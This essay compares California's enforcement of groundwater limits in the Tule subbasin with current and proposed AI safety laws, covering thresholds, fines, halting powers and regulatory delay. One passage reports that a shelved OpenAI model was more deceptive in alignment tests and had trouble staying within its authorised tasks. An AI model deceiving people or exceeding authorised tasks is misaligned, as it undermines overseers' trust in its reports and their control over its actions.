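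Redacting test results is justified because a detailed account of why a model nearly reached a weapons threshold could help someone build the weapon. This reason does not apply to a finding that a developer never defined a term like "meaningful", which would not help an attacker.

### Who would have the last word under federal law

No federal law yet gives anyone final authority over a frontier developer's threshold. Developers keep that authority under the voluntary scheme that the White House settled for in June 2026, because they can decline to take part.

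The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. They would not have to pass the tests to release a system. The bill leaves permanent rules to Congress, which would act on a plan from the energy secretary. Officials would therefore learn much more about a model than they do now, but would not gain a clear power to reject the threshold its developer had chosen.

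Any law that created such a power would also have to specify who must go to court first. In California, the Board acts and its opponents have to sue. If a regulator instead had to persuade a judge before it could stop a release, the developer could release the model before the judge ruled. This difference matters more for AI than for groundwater, because a company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights.

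Courts can still block a regulator that is allowed to act first. One county judge kept the Board out of an entire basin for more than a year, and the appeal court objected that the judge's order covered far more than the claim that justified it. Congress could apply the same principle to AI by limiting any injunction to the model in dispute, so that a developer with a good case could get relief without suspending the rules for everyone else.

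## What happens after a breach or a failed plan

A regulator can act because a reading has crossed a threshold or because the plan containing the threshold is inadequate. In California's system, the local agency responds first to a crossed threshold, under its own plan. Along the Friant-Kern Canal, for example, pumping restrictions tighten in tiers as the land sinks. The state has intervened in the San Joaquin Valley because plans failed review.

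The second trigger is necessary because an agency may never breach a lenient threshold. If it sets its limit 200 feet too deep, for example, a regulator who waited for a breach might never act. But reviewing a plan can take years, and the land may keep sinking in the meantime.

### Probation and what it costs

The California Department of Water Resources found the Tule subbasin's groundwater plans inadequate on 2 March 2023 (*Statement of Findings*, 2023). The State Water Board put the subbasin on probation on 17 September 2024. From January 2025, most people who pumped groundwater there had to measure how much they took each month so they could report it to the state. The first reports were due in February 2026, but the Board moved the deadline to May.

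Pumpers also pay the state $300 a year for each well and $20 for each acre-foot, according to the State Water Board's *Tule Subbasin*. Suppose a farm has two wells and pumps 3,000 acre-feet a year, enough to cover 1,000 acres to a depth of three feet. Its bill is:

(2 × $300) + (3,000 × $20) = $60,600

A farm has little to gain by withholding a report, because the Board can add 25 percent for each month of delay, up to three times the annual fee. The Board can also investigate how much the farm pumped and charge the farm for the investigation.

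Households that use two acre-feet or less are exempt. In April 2026 the Board also excused anyone who pumps 20 acre-feet or less, except from wells within two miles of the canal. About half of Tule's pumpers are that small, and together they use less than 2 percent of the groundwater, according to Baker Manock & Jensen's *Central Valley SGMA and SWRCB Updates* (2026). The Board therefore lost very little information by excusing them. The AI laws in California and New York also reserve their main duties for large companies, but the case for doing so is weaker because a small company might build a dangerous model, while a small well cannot do much damage to a canal.

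The fees pay for the state's oversight and do not limit pumping. At $20 an acre-foot, they are less than a tenth of the roughly $213 penalty that Eastern Tule and the Friant Water Authority had expected for excessive pumping. SJV Water's *State board denies requests by Tulare County farmers* reported that the eight agencies that asked for exemptions in 2025 were trying to save their farmers up to $12 million. That is about 1.5 percent of the current $797 million estimate for repairing the canal.

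### The first state limits on pumping

The next stage is an interim plan, which the Board can write and adopt if the local agencies have not fixed their own plans within a year of probation. The Board can restrict pumping or fine people for exceeding their allotments only after it adopts this plan, as it explained when it put Tule on probation. SJV Water's *State readies for next phase in Tulare County pumping crackdown* notes that Tule's plan would be the state's first attempt to impose pumping limits on landowners.

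In April 2026 Board staff were aiming for a hearing at the end of 2027. On 16 July they told local managers that they were considering two phases, with the first much sooner. The State Water Board presentation sets out this schedule for 2027:

- January: staff release a draft;
- February: they notify everyone who pumps in the basin;
- March: they release the final draft;
- April: the Board votes.

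The Board does not appear to have changed this schedule since. The first phase would deal with subsidence. It may ban pumping around the canal, with exceptions for human health and safety, and set a timetable for cuts elsewhere. SJV Water's *State poised to nix pumping along Friant-Kern Canal in Tulare County* reports that the affected zone would extend two miles from the canal. The second phase would restrict pumping throughout the subbasin to protect drinking-water wells and important structures. The fee would also rise to $35 an acre-foot, raising the example farm's bill to $105,600 if the charge per well stayed the same.

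The staff had good reason to hurry, because land in Lower Tule's area had sunk by up to 7.7 feet since 2015. When the Board imposed probation in 2024, it estimated the damage to the canal at nearly $500 million. The bill seems to have grown by about $300 million in under two years, judging by the $797 million figure, though the two estimates may not cover the same work.

The limits could be severe. Walnut Quarterly (2026), a growers' magazine, reports that Lower Tule staff thought the state might allow less than 0.25 acre-feet per acre, or three inches of water. The crop in the earlier rainfall example needed 36 inches. Farmers with enough canal water could continue farming, but many others would have to leave land unplanted. This is a second-hand account of a plan that the Board has not yet published.

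Local managers had not expected a ban so soon. Two days before the July meeting, Sean Geivet, who manages the Porterville agency, said a ban on pumping within two or three miles of the canal was "never gonna happen". Farmers have planted much of that land with citrus and pistachios, and the Board would vote as the trees entered their growing season. A farmer can skip a year of corn, but an orchard may die without water. The tiers would have approached a ban in steps, giving farmers time to prepare.

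The local agencies can still leave probation if they fix their plans first. The day before the July meeting, they intended to submit a new plan in June 2027, according to SJV Water's *Tulare water managers brace for state action on excessive groundwater pumping*. That would be two months after the Board's vote. They were also negotiating with the Friant Water Authority over the canal and might agree to a no-pumping zone themselves.

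Even a strict interim plan would not include a programme to repair household wells, so families whose wells fail would still depend on local agencies for repairs. In April, Board staff urged the agencies not to dissolve, because local bodies can act "faster, cheaper, and more effectively than the Board".

### When the agency with the rules breaks up

Eastern Tule, the agency behind the canal tiers, had already lost much of its territory as landowners and water districts formed their own agencies. By January 2026 it had decided not to allocate water or charge extraction fees for the year, according to a headline in the California Water Law & Policy Reporter (2026). In June a successor agency received advice that it could not enforce its predecessor's limits. In July SJV Water described "wild west" overpumping in Eastern Tule's former area, where no rules applied.

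Probation allowed the Board to require meters and reports near the canal, but the Board could not limit pumping until it adopted an interim plan. The state was therefore collecting better data on pumping while some of the limits on it disappeared.

This could happen to an AI developer too. Suppose a company promises to keep a model behind strict filters, then sells the model to a buyer whose safety framework has a higher threshold. Without a law to the contrary, the buyer could argue that it never made that promise. A legislature could prevent this by holding the buyer to the seller's limits until a regulator approves new ones. California could have applied the same rule to agencies that split up.

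### The basins that avoided probation

Four of the six basins whose plans failed in March 2023 returned to the Department's oversight without going on probation:

| Basin | Outcome | Months after the failed review |
|---|---|---|
| Tulare Lake | Probation, April 2024 | 13 |
| Tule | Probation, September 2024 | 18 |
| Chowchilla | Returned to the Department, June 2025 | 27 |
| Kern | Returned, September 2025 | 30 |
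| Kaweah | Returned, December 2025 | 33 |
| Delta-Mendota | Returned, April 2026 | 37 |

The 23 agencies in Delta-Mendota had written six plans that were inconsistent with one another. They replaced these with a single plan in 2024 and added a programme to help owners of drinking-water wells, according to the State Water Board's *Delta-Mendota Subbasin exits state intervention, returns to DWR oversight*. The Board found that the revised plans for Chowchilla and Kaweah also dealt with subsidence and damage to wells.

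These results suggest that the threat of probation works better than probation itself, since neither basin that went on probation has come off it, but the threat may explain only part of the difference. The other four basins had at least 27 months to revise their plans before the Board made its decision, while Tulare Lake had 13 and Tule 18. They could also watch what happened to the first two, and their problems may have been easier to fix.

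Tulare Lake's record is also hard to interpret because a lawsuit interrupted its probation. The first injunction only delayed the state's demands. After the appeals court lifted it, the Board ordered farmers to report what they had pumped since July 2024, according to SJV Water (2025).

### What AI laws do after a breach

The two triggers have different consequences under the AI laws now in force:

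| Law | A model crosses the developer's threshold | The threshold itself is too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| California groundwater law, for comparison | The local agency acts under its plan | The state can impose probation, then its own plan |
| California's SB 53 | The developer does what its framework promises, or risks a fine | No consequence |
| EU AI Act | The developer does what its framework promises, and the Commission can act if it finds a serious risk | The Commission can require changes or fine the developer if it has failed in its duties |

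When New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, it will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, the same as SB 53's maximum, and up to $3 million for later ones. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer violates the Act, refuses to hand over documents or give access to a model, or ignores an order to reduce a risk.

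For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum is:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

Suppose delaying a release to add safeguards would cost this company $100 million. If the company cared only about money, a guaranteed fine of $1 million would not change its decision, but a one-in-four chance of the full European fine would, because the expected cost would be $150 million. Companies also care about their reputations, and each violation of SB 53 could bring a separate fine, but California's maximum is too low to deter a large developer by itself.

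The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026 under the EU Act's timetable. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or an order over a frontier model since then. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 either.

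Tule's reporting system has an advantage over both laws because a pumper who files late can face a charge set by a published formula, and the Board doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. SB 53 relies on the attorney general to sue. An AI law could impose a daily charge for clear failures, such as a missing safety report, and reserve lawsuits for disputes over whether a developer kept its promises.

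### Who can stop a model

The Commission can take a model off the EU market, but the AI Act does not expressly empower it to halt a training run. A company could therefore argue that a model for its own staff was outside the Commission's authority. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act empowers officials to stop training or release.

In the clearest recent example of a halt, OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

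OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. The cost may have been modest, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news broke, but the company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. No American law required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 or would have stopped it from changing its mind. The levels in its *Preparedness Framework* do not cover deception, so an outsider could not have used them to predict the decision.

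Anthropic has been linked to two different proposals for a government power to halt AI. The first was a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

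A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would let government block risky training and would require developers to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

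The word "imminent" is the main weakness of the October draft. In early 2023, half of the three-foot allowance along the Friant-Kern Canal was still left, so a lawyer would have struggled to call the canal's failure imminent. Once the failure was imminent, a court order might have come too late, because the clay could have kept compacting. An AI model in training is even further from the harm. Officials might have strong evidence that it could help someone make a biological weapon, but no evidence that anybody was about to try.

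A court hearing gives a developer some protection from an official with a grudge. Congress could keep that protection and still drop the imminence requirement. For example, it could require officials to show that a model had probably crossed a stated capability threshold and that its safeguards were inadequate. A judge could assess that before anyone had planned an attack.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that big companies shape rules to suit themselves. Large developers can afford assessments and outside testing more easily than small ones, but a power to block the riskiest training would mainly restrict the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further than Amodei and in early December again urged a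 pause, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

### Four years to a binding limit

If the Board votes on schedule, Tule will have its first state pumping limits 49 months after the Department rejected its plans:

| Step | Date | Months after the failed review |
|---|---|---|
| Department rejects the revised plans | March 2023 | 0 |
| Board imposes probation | September 2024 | 18 |
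| Board may adopt an interim plan | October 2025 | 31 |
| First pumping reports are due | May 2026 | 38 |
| Board votes on the first limits | April 2027 | 49 |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two and a half months apart. At that pace, the number of releases in 49 months would be:

49 ÷ 2.5 = about 20

Two releases are a small sample, and the second was an update. Counting only larger steps, such as the 13 months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, gives nearly four generations over Tule's timetable. By either count, an AI regulator on that timetable would be imposing limits on a model its developer had long since replaced.

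Only part of the delay comes from the law, which gave the local agencies a year after probation to fix their plans. The Board took 18 months to impose probation, and its vote on the first limits will come another 18 months after it could have adopted an interim plan. Much of that time went to reviewing new plans, deciding on exemptions and collecting pumping data. This work was useful, but farmers could keep pumping while it was done.

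In Tule, delay has mostly favoured the people who want to keep pumping. An AI regulator could avoid this by publishing a default set of restrictions in advance and applying them the same day a developer's framework failed review. The developer could take a month or a year to produce a better framework, but it couldn't release the model in the meantime, so it would have a reason to hurry.

Such restrictions would sometimes fall on a safe model and harm its users, some of whom might be defending hospitals or power stations against cyberattack. The default should therefore be something narrower than a complete ban where that would work. A regulator could order limits like those OpenAI put on Astra in August, let a small group of defenders use the model, and set a date for the order to expire unless renewed.

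The waiting period in Amodei's proposal would also give reviewers time before the next model is under way, though perhaps not enough. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 85 days from first access to publication. That would just fit within a 90-day wait but would overrun a 60-day one by 25 days.
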